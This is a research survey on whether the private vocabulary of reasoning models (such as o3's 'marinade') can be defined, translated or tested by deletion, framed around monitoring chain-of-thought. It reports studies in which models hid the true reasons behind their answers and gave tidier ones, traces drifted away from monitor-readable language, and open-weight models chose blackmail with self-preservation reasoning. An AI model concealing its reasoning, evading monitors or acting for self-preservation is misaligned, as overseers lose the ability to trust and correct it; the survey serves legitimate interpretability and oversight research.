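Philosophers call the first kind of knowledge *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of one's own states that doesn't depend on evidence an observer could also use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example where a model only seems to have it. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could correctly identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. But a different model can infer the temperature at least as accurately from the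 same prompt and sentence.

GPT-5's definition of "marinade" looks much the same. A reader who has never used GPT-5 could guess "requirement" from METR's line, and the mentions of soaking and baking could come from the word's ordinary meaning. GPT-5 could have given this answer without any private knowledge of the word, though the answer may still be right.

Asking a model to define a word without showing it the passage is one way to test for private knowledge. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a test of newly coined Korean words, shows how much a passage can help. A model judge scored GPT-5.4's definitions 7.49 out of 10 without examples of use and 8.69 with them. The score without examples is already high, possibly because people coined these words and GPT-5.4 saw them in training or guessed their meanings from their parts. Asked to define "marinade" without a passage, a model will probably describe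 a sauce. If it gives the "requirement" reading after being told that the word has a special use in reasoning traces, it may have learned that reading from public discussion of METR's report.

Asking the model for a definition several times can expose a guess, but consistent answers may only show that the passage strongly suggests one meaning. The most informative check is to give the same passage to a different model. If its definition is just as good, the first model could have inferred its own from the passage, without any private knowledge.

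The choice of the other model matters. Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments about language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-report. For "marinade", o3 would be a poor outsider because it shares GPT-5's vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would be better because it doesn't show the vocabulary, but it is a weaker model, so a strong model from another developer should be tested too.

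### Words whose meaning is known in advance

Nobody has a confirmed definition of "marinade" to check a model's answer against. To test whether a model can define a word it has learned to use, researchers need a word whose meaning they chose themselves. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed a way to make one, called neologism learning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested whether a model could explain such words. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google, so their results are indirect evidence about the private vocabulary of reasoning models.

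A model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*, before the first layer does any work. Hewitt and colleagues added a new token $c$ to Gemma's vocabulary, gave it the embedding of an ordinary word to start from, and adjusted only those numbers:

$$\min_{E_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{+}, y^{-})\right].$$

Here $x$ is a question followed by "Give me a $c$ answer", $y^{+}$ is an answer that shows the intended concept, and $y^{-}$ is the kind of answer Gemma would normally give. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $y^{+}$ becomes more likely, both on its own and relative to $y^{-}$. The rest of the model stays frozen. Each word had 2,100 training examples, none of which described the concept, so a correct description would mean that Gemma could describe a concept it had learned only from examples.

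The researchers then asked Gemma four questions about each word, phrasing each question three ways. Gemma had to list synonyms, describe the answers the word called for, describe their tone, and write an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. They wrote the opening of each reply so Gemma couldn't easily decline. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into a single instruction, the long gloss. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) later reused these questions.

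To check a gloss, the researchers put it in place of the word and measured how Gemma's answers changed. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. The score is the share of the gap closed between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{x - x_{\text{base}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}}.$$

For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, while the examples for the single-sentence word averaged 1.2. Asking for a "statement" answer cut the average to 7.0, closing 86% of the gap.

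| Intended concept | Trained word | Long gloss | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
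| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The long glosses did nearly as well as the words themselves, while single synonyms did much worse. This is the best controlled evidence that a model can describe a word it has learned to use. But the 83% probably overstates how well Gemma understood its own words. Every question on the questionnaire included the phrase "Give me a $c$ answer", so the word could change the style of the reply as well as its content. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed Gemma's frequent use of "like" in this way, in which case the gloss came partly from Gemini's observations of Gemma's replies.

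The score also measures only one feature of the answers. The gloss for wrong answers did better than the trained word on this score, but it was an instruction for Gemma to respond with things like a randomly selected word or a string of characters. Such gibberish counts as a wrong answer, but it isn't what most people mean by "wrong answer".

The new words for "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers all started from the embedding of "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", and its synonyms for the wrong-answer word included "small", "tiny" and "little". Gemma seems to have described "single" instead of what the new words had come to do. This mistake would be especially easy to make with "marinade", so a definition that mentions soaking could have the same fault.

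### Synonyms that only work on machines

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave an invented pronunciation, and listed "lack" among the synonyms. The etymology was nonsense, but when the researchers asked for a "lack answer", Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in this style, Gemma gave the instructions "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

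The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. Adding an arbitrary word to the request doesn't have this effect. Asking Gemma for a "record answer" left its average at 42.8 sentences. So a model can give a false account of a word and still produce a synonym that works. A human reader would probably have discarded "lack" along with the Greek.

A sensible synonym can also fail the test, so a low score doesn't always mean that a gloss is wrong. Gemma offered "detailed" for the word that meant long answers, but asking for a "detailed answer" made its answers slightly shorter, 733 words on average instead of 778. Gemma's answers were already long, and even the trained word closed only 36% of the gap.

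A capable model can learn a lot about a new word from context alone. Hewitt and colleagues gave models ten examples of a new word in the prompt, with no training. Across five concepts, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on average, and Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. Each example paired an answer that fitted the word with one that didn't, and reasoning traces don't contain such clear examples. Still, if GPT-5 defines "marinade" well after seeing ten good passages, it may have worked out the meaning entirely from those passages.

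"Marinade" is a harder case than any of these trained words. Everything Gemma learned about a new word sits in one embedding, which the model looks up whenever the word appears in a question. OpenAI's training could change any of o3's parameters. What o3 learned about "marinade" may lie mostly in the computation that makes it write the word, and a question about the word's meaning might never trigger that computation. Gemma could read its new words but not write them. Each new word also had a single intended meaning with a measurable effect, whereas "marinade" may have two senses or none, and nobody knows what behaviour it should produce.

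### Can models report what happens inside them?

To define a word, a model only needs to report something it has learned, which may be easier than observing its own computation. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features in a decision by randomly generated amounts, and the models could then report those amounts accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that this study had strong controls against models inferring the answer from the input, but that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves. Such recall would weaken a claim about introspection, but it is enough to define a word.

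Some evidence also suggests that models can report on their current activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models by adding the activation pattern for a known concept and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, and said it was related to loudness or shouting. Even with the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

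In another experiment, which is closer to the problem of private terms, Lindsey put the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong, and in the next turn Claude called it an accident. But if Lindsey first added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. So Claude's explanation of the word depended partly on its earlier activations, although here they led it to a false explanation. If GPT-5 works similarly, it is best to ask about "marinade" in the same conversation, while the trace is still in its context, rather than in a new chat.

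*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its experiments changed a model's activations while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports changed too. The model couldn't have inferred the difference from the text.

Singh and colleagues are more sceptical. In some earlier studies, models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict the labels at least as well from the input embeddings alone. They also repeated Lindsey's injection test on four open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported these as injections too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual without identifying its source. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, so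 it is unclear whether those would do better.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect an injected concept without being able to say which concept it is. This objection matters more for definitions, because a model with only that ability might notice that "marinade" is an odd thing to have written but couldn't explain what the word meant.

Even when a model has the relevant information, it may not report it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted hints into the models' reasoning traces that gave a reason to leave out an obvious choice. Some reasons were extreme, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and others were plausible, such as avoiding him because pseudoscientific groups had misused his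 name. The obvious choice appeared in over 99% of lists without a hint, but in 8% to 26% with an extreme hint, depending on the model.

The researchers then asked the models why they hadn't mentioned Einstein. After extreme hints, Qwen3-8B disclosed the real reason 1.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1% and Qwen3-235B 17.9%. After plausible hints, the rates rose to 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The models usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as covering a range of fields.

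In the full transcripts that Hao and colleagues print, a system prompt had told DeepSeek-R1 that its thinking was private. In one of them, R1 recalls the real reason and then writes that it can't reveal it. So the low rates partly reflect a refusal to tell rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The rates also seem to include cases where the model had listed Einstein anyway and had nothing to disclose. If so, R1's rate after plausible hints could be as high as 63% among the lists that left the item out. The plausible hints are the closer comparison, because using "marinade" to mean "requirement" isn't embarrassing. Even with those hints, two of the three models often gave a tidy explanation instead of the true one.

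### A protocol for eliciting and scoring a gloss

Definitions are easy to collect, so it makes sense to gather many and treat each as a guess to test. Nobody appears to have run a full procedure of this kind on o3 or GPT-5, but it could work as follows.

1. Collect a random sample of passages that contain the word, including loops, and set half of them aside.
2. For each remaining passage, ask "What does 'marinade' mean here, if anything?" Don't suggest that the word belongs to the model or that it must have a meaning. Ask in the original conversation if you have access to it. Also have the model continue from "marinade, meaning...", with any later explanation cut off. Run each prompt about twenty times.
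3. Repeat the questions without the passage, and again with an ordinary word such as "bicycle" in place of "marinade". A model that confidently explains what it means by "ensure bicycle" will explain anything.
4. Put the same questions to other models that don't use the word.
5. Have someone who doesn't know where each answer came from group the answers by meaning.
6. Test the most common definitions on the passages you set aside.

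The groups from step 5 give a score for consistency. If $n$ answers fall into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$, the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree is

$$C = \frac{\sum_k n_k(n_k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose twelve of twenty answers are "requirement", four are "let it soak", and the other four all differ. Then $C$ is about 0.38. If "bicycle" scores about the same, the consistency of the "marinade" answers comes from the passage or from how the model tends to answer such questions.

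Step 6 needs a test that a vague definition can fail. One option is to give a judge a definition of "marinade" and two passages, one with "marinade" blanked out and the other with a different private term blanked out, such as "vantage". The judge picks the passage where "marinade" belongs. Guessing would be right half the time. The judge should do this with GPT-5's definition and with the best definition from another model. The difference in accuracy measures how much GPT-5 contributed beyond what an outsider could infer.

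For example, suppose the judge is right on 70% of 200 pairs with GPT-5's definition and on 68% with the outsider's. A gap that small could easily be chance, so GPT-5's definition may be useful, but there is no sign that GPT-5 had information the outsider lacked. Results of 80% and 60% would be much harder to explain by chance. They would suggest that GPT-5 drew on something it learned in training, provided the outsider was equally capable and its training data included at least as much online text about the word.

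Agreement between models should not add to the score on its own. In *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), three models from different developers described their own processing with overlapping words such as "shimmer", "pulse" and "loop". To test whether these words tracked anything real, the researchers compared the words in these self-descriptions with the same words in descriptions of other things, and used common words as a further control.

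A researcher who can edit the traces should also run a plug-in evaluation, which replaces the word with the definition and checks how closely the model's continuations match those that follow the original word.

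## Using other models as readers and translators

A model can show that it understands a private term without defining it. If it reads the first part of a trace and correctly predicts the conclusion, but would have failed without the term, it has recovered some of the term's meaning from the text alone. A correct prediction alone isn't enough, because a model can often reach the right conclusion by skipping the odd words.

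The method needs only text, so anyone with enough o3 or GPT-5 traces could use it. So far, researchers have mainly applied it to small models they trained themselves and to open-weight reasoning models, as stand-ins for models like these.

### The partial-trace test

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used the following test on arithmetic word problems.

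1. The writer, which is the model under study, answers a question and produces a full trace.
2. The researchers cut the trace at each tenth of its length. This gives ten partial traces, from an empty one to the first 90%.
3. A reader model receives one partial trace, without the question, and guesses the writer's final answer.
4. The guess succeeds if it matches the writer's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

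Hiding the question stops the reader from solving the problem on its own, and the empty trace shows how often guessing succeeds. Step 4 is included because a reader that follows a mistaken argument should arrive at the same mistake.

In one example, Sarah spends $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens. A reader who has seen just over 60% of the trace knows both amounts and can easily guess $16.

The order of a model's steps also affects the score. In a problem about sheep in three cities, one model adds 80, 160 and 20 in a single step to get 260. Another first adds 160 and 80 to get 240, then adds the last 20. A reader shown the second model's working only up to 240 might well give 240 as the answer and fail, even if it interpreted every word correctly.

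### Two kinds of training compared

Sullivan and Koller started from three small base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They trained each one on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, using either reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final answer, or *supervised fine-tuning*, which taught the model to imitate worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. The readers were three small instruction-following models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families.

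The researchers first compared the best checkpoint from each run. A more accurate model might write more predictable traces whatever its language is like, so they repeated the comparison with checkpoints of similar accuracy. In the table, a negative difference means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to read than those from fine-tuning.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
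| Accuracy before training | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Difference in legibility, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference when sibling runs read, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Difference when sibling runs read, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

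Compared with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning clearly made Llama's and Gemma's traces harder to follow and made almost no difference to Qwen's. The figures are differences in area under a curve, so −0.24 doesn't mean that readers guessed right 24 percentage points less often.

Sullivan and Koller think this is because Qwen could already do much of the task. After answering, the untrained models went on to invent and answer more questions. Qwen's last answer was right 20% of the time, but its score rose to 61% when its first answers were counted too, so much of its improvement could come from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma reached only 8% and 3% on the same count, so they had to learn new behaviour, which Sullivan and Koller think changed their language as a side effect.

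The results fit that explanation, but only one of the three models showed no drift, and it differs from the others in more than its starting ability. A better test would train Qwen on a task it can't yet do and Llama on one it can. The comparison also doesn't separate how much reinforcement learning worsened the traces from how much fine-tuning improved them. People wrote the worked solutions in a tidy style that may be especially easy for the reader models to follow.

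The drift was mild. In one problem, John takes his dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. After reinforcement learning, Llama writes that "The cost of the dog is $100", although $100 is the cost of the grooming. This is a very minor example of a private term. A reader who takes the phrase literally will still subtract $30 and predict $70, so a reader can pass the test while misunderstanding the phrase. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their models' traces became as illegible as some from frontier models.

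They also checked whether the models used their traces. In nearly all runs, the model gave its eventual answer a higher probability as it saw more of its trace. The exceptions were among the Gemma fine-tuning checkpoints chosen for similar accuracy. The researchers then swapped in a trace of similar length that the model had written for another question. The probability of the original answer fell by an average of 0.69 in one of Llama's reinforcement-learning runs and 0.90 in one of Qwen's, but by only 0.05 in one of those Gemma checkpoints. So the content of the traces generally mattered, but the swap changed the numbers as well as the words, and a model that used only the numbers would have given the same result.

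### Sibling models as readers

If training on the same task gave models the same private vocabulary, one run could be used to interpret another. To test this, Sullivan and Koller replaced the instruction-following readers with the other four runs of the same model and training method. Llama and Gemma runs read one another less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, while Qwen runs read one another better.

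The researchers infer that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, and warn that even a model trained on the same data may not be able to monitor another. However, the experiment changed the models reading the traces as well as those writing them, so a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning might be worse at guessing from any partial trace. Matching accuracy on full problems doesn't rule that out. The fine-tuned runs also shared a style because they had imitated the same solutions. A more direct test would have each run read its own partial traces as well as its siblings'. If it predicted its own answers much better, that would suggest a language peculiar to that run.

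Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a related model can reliably interpret another model's vocabulary. Before using o3 to interpret GPT-5's traces, researchers should test how well o3 predicts GPT-5's answers.

### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller also prove three theorems about *language drift*, which they define as a distance between what people would write and what a model writes. For a question $x$, let $P(z,y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person would write trace $z$ and answer $y$, and let $\pi(z,y\mid x)$ be the model's probability of doing so. The drift is

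$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero if the model writes everything as often as people would, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something people might write approaches zero. Nobody knows $P$, so the experiments use legibility as a rough substitute.

Drift in this sense is different from unreadability. A model that writes exactly like a person half the time and produces "marinade" loops the other half gives every human text at least half its human probability, so its drift is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A model that almost always gives the same clear textbook solution can have arbitrarily large drift, because it hardly ever writes the other things people would write.

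The first theorem is that reinforcement learning on answers alone sets no upper limit on drift. The proof constructs a model that nearly always writes one fixed, very unlikely trace, followed by the best answer. Its reward never falls below the starting model's, while its drift can grow indefinitely. The same proof works if the fixed trace is clear English, because the drift comes from the model no longer writing anything else. The theorem concerns only what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that permitting drift doesn't cause it.

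The second theorem is that supervised fine-tuning does have an upper limit. This training penalises a model for giving a very low probability to text that might appear among its examples. The proof assumes that every possible text has some chance of appearing there, so the model can't abandon human writing completely. But the limit depends on the examples and could be enormous. Examples full of "marinade" would teach a model to write "marinade" without exceeding the limit.

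The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher expected reward. The best possible model never gives a wrong answer, and because people sometimes do, its drift is infinite. A model under a finite cap therefore cannot reach the best reward, and moving it slightly towards the best model would raise its reward but exceed the cap.

Nothing in this argument requires the traces to change. Suppose people give the right answer 90% of the time and one particular wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever trace they write. A model that copies their traces exactly but errs only 1% of the time has a drift of

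$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}\approx 0.14.$$

If the model's error rate falls to one in a million, its drift rises to about 1.06. Its reward has improved, but a person might still have written any of its traces.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can lie wholly in the answers, but reply that human traces lead to wrong answers on problems people can't solve, so a model that writes the same traces and then answers correctly must be interpreting them differently. But the model could also write a new trace that anyone could read but nobody would have thought of, which would count as drift too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better performance requires unreadable words, and Sullivan and Koller report no experiment on it. R1 performed slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for using one language, which is consistent with a trade-off, but this result covers only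 one way of enforcing legibility.

### Why a legibility score is not a translation

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) applied a similar test to 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models. The problems came from competition mathematics (MATH), law-school admission tests (LSAT) and GPQA's science questions. Two weak models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, tried to finish each problem when given progressively longer parts of a trace. Each reasoning model's score was the weak models' average accuracy across all lengths.

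More accurate models tended to get slightly lower legibility scores, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the highest accuracy, 81%, but ranked 11th for legibility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for legibility with an accuracy of 70%. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the text before the answer first appeared, the new ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original, so the ranking wasn't just a result of traces stating the answer early. The choice of reader also made little difference, as Phi's and Llama's rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

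Schoen reports that gpt-oss-120b doesn't use o3's strange vocabulary, so private terms are unlikely to explain its low ranking. The model's traces are fairly short, and a weak reader may need the steps they leave out.

Another method is to have a capable model grade the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user could follow the text unaided) and for coverage (whether the trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). They graded only traces that led to correct answers on hard problems. Five models averaged 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95.3% to 99.4% for coverage. Gpt-oss-120b scored 99.7% for legibility, although it came 11th of 12 in the other study. A capable grader can find a trace easy to follow even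 when a weak model can't finish the problem from part of it.

Emmons and colleagues tested the grader on deliberately damaged traces, including some that imitated the odd style Schoen's group had described. Changes meant to make the text illegible lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 50%, so a grader like this could help find passages worth decoding. But the researchers' instructions include an example in which clear, complete German reasoning about an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage, even though a bilingual reader could translate it easily. Conversely, an ordinary sentence containing "watchers" could get full marks even if training had changed what the word refers to.

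A model may also score low on a prediction test because it lacks knowledge of the subject, which a better translation wouldn't supply. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether traces were correct, and measured what share of the traces flagged as wrong were in fact wrong. On mathematics with planted errors, this share was much higher for writers with high legibility scores, with a correlation of 0.90 when Phi was the judge. On the science questions, the correlation was 0.77, but it fell to −0.09 after the researchers controlled for trace length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the facts needed to check the science.

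Understanding a model's words may also reveal little about how they affect its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that twice stops to look for a mistake in a geometry problem, in sentences that are both easy to understand. The first check, for an error in how it set up the problem, has no effect on its chance of reaching its eventual answer. When it later checks whether it misplaced point A, that chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Models that judged the importance of such steps from the text did better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best achievable score.

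### Translating "Claudish"

"Claudish" is a nickname for the prose style of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It appears in text written for users, so it is only loosely comparable to o3's traces. Typical expressions include "load-bearing", "gated on" and "byte-identical". Yuntian Deng, who created a Claudish translator, says in the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* that many of these words already exist in technical fields. They are hard to follow because Claude uses them so often and packs so much into each sentence.

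In an example from Sullivan and Koller, the translator turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." A programmer would know that landing a change means merging it into the shared code, and that a gate is a condition someone has to meet first. They would need to unpack the original sentence, but wouldn't have to discover what any word means.

To build the translator, Deng, Nie and Shieber (*Compile by Training*, 2026) wrote a description of the task for each direction. Larger models turned the descriptions into example translations, which the researchers used to train a small add-on for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The Claudish-to-English description specifies direct wording that keeps the meaning but drops redundant contrasts and structural metaphors. The public demo completed 100,747 translations between 22 August and 2 September 2026.

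The training examples came from these descriptions, so the method depends on someone already knowing how the style works. To handle "marinade", the description would have to define it. If it defined the word as "requirement", the translator would probably turn o3's "Let's marinade." into a fluent English sentence about requirements. Translations from English into Claudish are partly caricature, since the translator's web page, ProgramAsWeights' *English ↔ Claudish*, describes its Claudish as "deliberately over-engineered".

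Deng and colleagues don't report testing whether the translations preserve meaning. On a benchmark of other text tasks, a GPT-5.5 judge accepted 83.6% of the outputs from programs built by the same method. The researchers warn that such programs can inherit errors from the models that write their examples.

### How to check a translation

Translating a passage into English and back is a weak check on the translation. A model that translates "marinade" as "requirement", and then "requirement" back as "marinade", will recover the original word even if "requirement" is the wrong meaning.

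Researchers can check translations of Claudish better because experts can read the original. An experienced programmer could answer detailed questions from the Claudish text while a newcomer answers them from the translation, and their answers should agree. Researchers can check some answers against the facts, such as who is allowed to merge under the project's settings. They can also change one detail in the original, such as "owners" to "reviewers", and see whether the translation changes in the same way.

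A faithful translation also has to keep the writer's mistakes. One of the Llama traces has "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25. A fluent translator might silently correct this to 25 − 2, which would hide the kind of error a monitor is looking for. Planting known errors in a sample of traces would show how often this happens.

The partial-trace test could compare possible glosses of "marinade", even though no expert can check them. A reader would receive the same partial traces in four versions, with "marinade" left in, deleted, replaced by "requirement", or replaced by an unrelated word such as "bicycle". Suppose the reader predicts the writer's next decision 55% of the time with "requirement" and 40% of the time with each of the other versions. Over enough traces, that would be good evidence that the gloss adds useful information.

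A model that translates whole passages for this test should see only the part of the trace that the reader will get, not the question. Otherwise it might solve the problem itself and put the answer into the translation. Even a clear success would show only that "requirement" helps the reader, not that GPT-5 uses "marinade" to mean "requirement".

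## Removing or replacing the words to see whether they matter

Testing whether the word "marinade" affects what GPT-5 does requires an experiment on GPT-5 itself. In a method called *resampling*, the experimenter removes or replaces the word in a trace, lets the model continue from the edited text many times, and compares the results with continuations of the original. If removing "marinade" from every trace doesn't change what GPT-5 does next, the word may have no meaning to find.

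Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes or replaces the private terms of o3 or GPT-5. A simple substitute would be to set the probability of the token "marinade" to zero and see whether the model performs worse, but a LessWrong user who wanted to try this found that OpenAI doesn't seem to offer the setting for its reasoning models. The available evidence comes from open-weight models, from strange words that users typed into o3's prompts, and from tests with tokens that are meaningless by design.

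### Four edits

An experimenter could test whether "marinade" matters in METR's line "Now we also must ensure marinade", which in the original trace introduces a call to a particular OpenAI model. They would cut the trace after "marinade" and make four edited versions by deleting the word or replacing it with the gloss "requirement", a random word such as "bicycle", or dots that take up the same number of tokens. GPT-5 would then continue each edited version and the unedited one 200 times. The experimenter could compare the share of finished programs that make the call.

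The rows below show five patterns the experiment could produce. All the numbers are invented.

| Original | Deleted | "Requirement" | "Bicycle" | Dots | What it suggests |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 70% | 52% | 69% | 50% | 53% | "Marinade" does something close to what "requirement" would do |
| 70% | 52% | 69% | 68% | 71% | The model needs a token there, but almost any token will do |
| 70% | 52% | 54% | 50% | 53% | "Marinade" matters, but the gloss is probably wrong |
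| 70% | 69% | 71% | 55% | 70% | "Bicycle" is disruptive, and "marinade" does nothing visible |
| 70% | 69% | 71% | 70% | 68% | Nothing visible depends on the word |

In the first row, deletion causes a drop of 18 percentage points. With 200 continuations per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 27 points, so the effect is probably real. It is less certain that "requirement" works as well as "marinade". The difference between them is 1 point, give or take 9, so the replacement could still lose more than half of what "marinade" contributes. About 2,000 continuations per version would narrow the margin to 3 points.

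This test covers only one occurrence of the word. Suppose a third of the uses of "marinade" serve some function, as Schoen guesses for such words in general. If deleting one of those lowers the score by 18 points and deleting any other use has no effect, the average drop over all uses is only 6 points. The experimenter should therefore test a random sample of occurrences and report the spread as well as the average.

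The comparison with "requirement" resembles the plug-in check that Hewitt and colleagues used on trained words. But they knew what each word was supposed to do, so they knew which behaviour to measure. An experimenter testing "marinade" has to choose which outcome to measure, and the word will look useless if it affects something else.

### Why an edit may show nothing

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked out how to measure the effect of a single sentence in a trace. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, and 20 of its traces on hard mathematics problems. For each sentence $S$, they let the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, where the model usually wrote some other sentence $T$. They then compared the two distributions of final answers:

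$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the answer with $S$ in place and $A'$ is the answer without it. The condition $T \not\approx S$ discards continuations where the model wrote something with much the same meaning as $S$. The score is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. Sentences in which the model planned or backtracked scored higher on average than sentences in which it carried out a calculation, because the calculation often followed from the plan anyway.

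These effects are shifts in probability. A sentence rarely decides the answer alone, and most sentences barely change its probability. Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations at each step and counted a step as consequential if it probably changed the chance of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 points. Such steps were relatively rare, and rarer still when the model's thinking mode was on. So if deleting "marinade" has no effect, the word may be no less meaningful than most of the plain English around it. Deleting ordinary words from the same traces would provide a useful baseline.

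The formula is hard to apply to "marinade" because the filter has to discard replacements that mean the same as the original, and nobody knows what "marinade" means. The experimenter can discard continuations that repeat the word, but if GPT-5 writes "requirement" and that is what "marinade" means, the answers will stay the same even if the original word affected them. GPT-5's replacements would, however, be a good source of glosses.

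A model can also repeat the removed content later in the trace. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) counted how many times they had to resample before a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the trace. In a test where four open-weight models could blackmail someone, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Statements that planned the blackmail were much harder to remove and had larger effects. If o3 repeats a word throughout a trace, deleting one instance would test very little. The experimenter would have to delete every instance and reject continuations where the word returned.

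Even when removed content doesn't return, the model may still be able to recover the answer from the rest of the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from deleting or altering one step at a time, and attributes them to this redundancy.

The result of a deletion test also depends on where the word appears and how hard the question is. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Deleting a "marinade" after that point would not change the answer, whatever the word meant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The written reasoning influenced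 the answer more on tasks that were harder for the model. A deletion test should therefore use questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and edit words that come before it has settled on an answer.

The opposite error is to mistake the model's reaction to clumsy editing for a reaction to the meaning. Macar and colleagues compared sentences they wrote themselves with sentences of similar meaning that the model had produced at the same point. In the blackmail test, the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the nearby text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the model's own. The handwritten sentences' effects on the final decision clustered near zero, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated the blackmail. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found another sign that edited text is foreign to a model. It checked 335 wordier rewrites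 of traces against what the model would have sampled, and the first token failed the check every time.

"Requirement" might therefore fail as a replacement for "marinade" because GPT-5 would never write it there, even if "marinade" does mean "requirement". A fairer test would use replacements to which GPT-5 gives a similar probability at that point, some close in meaning to "requirement" and some not.

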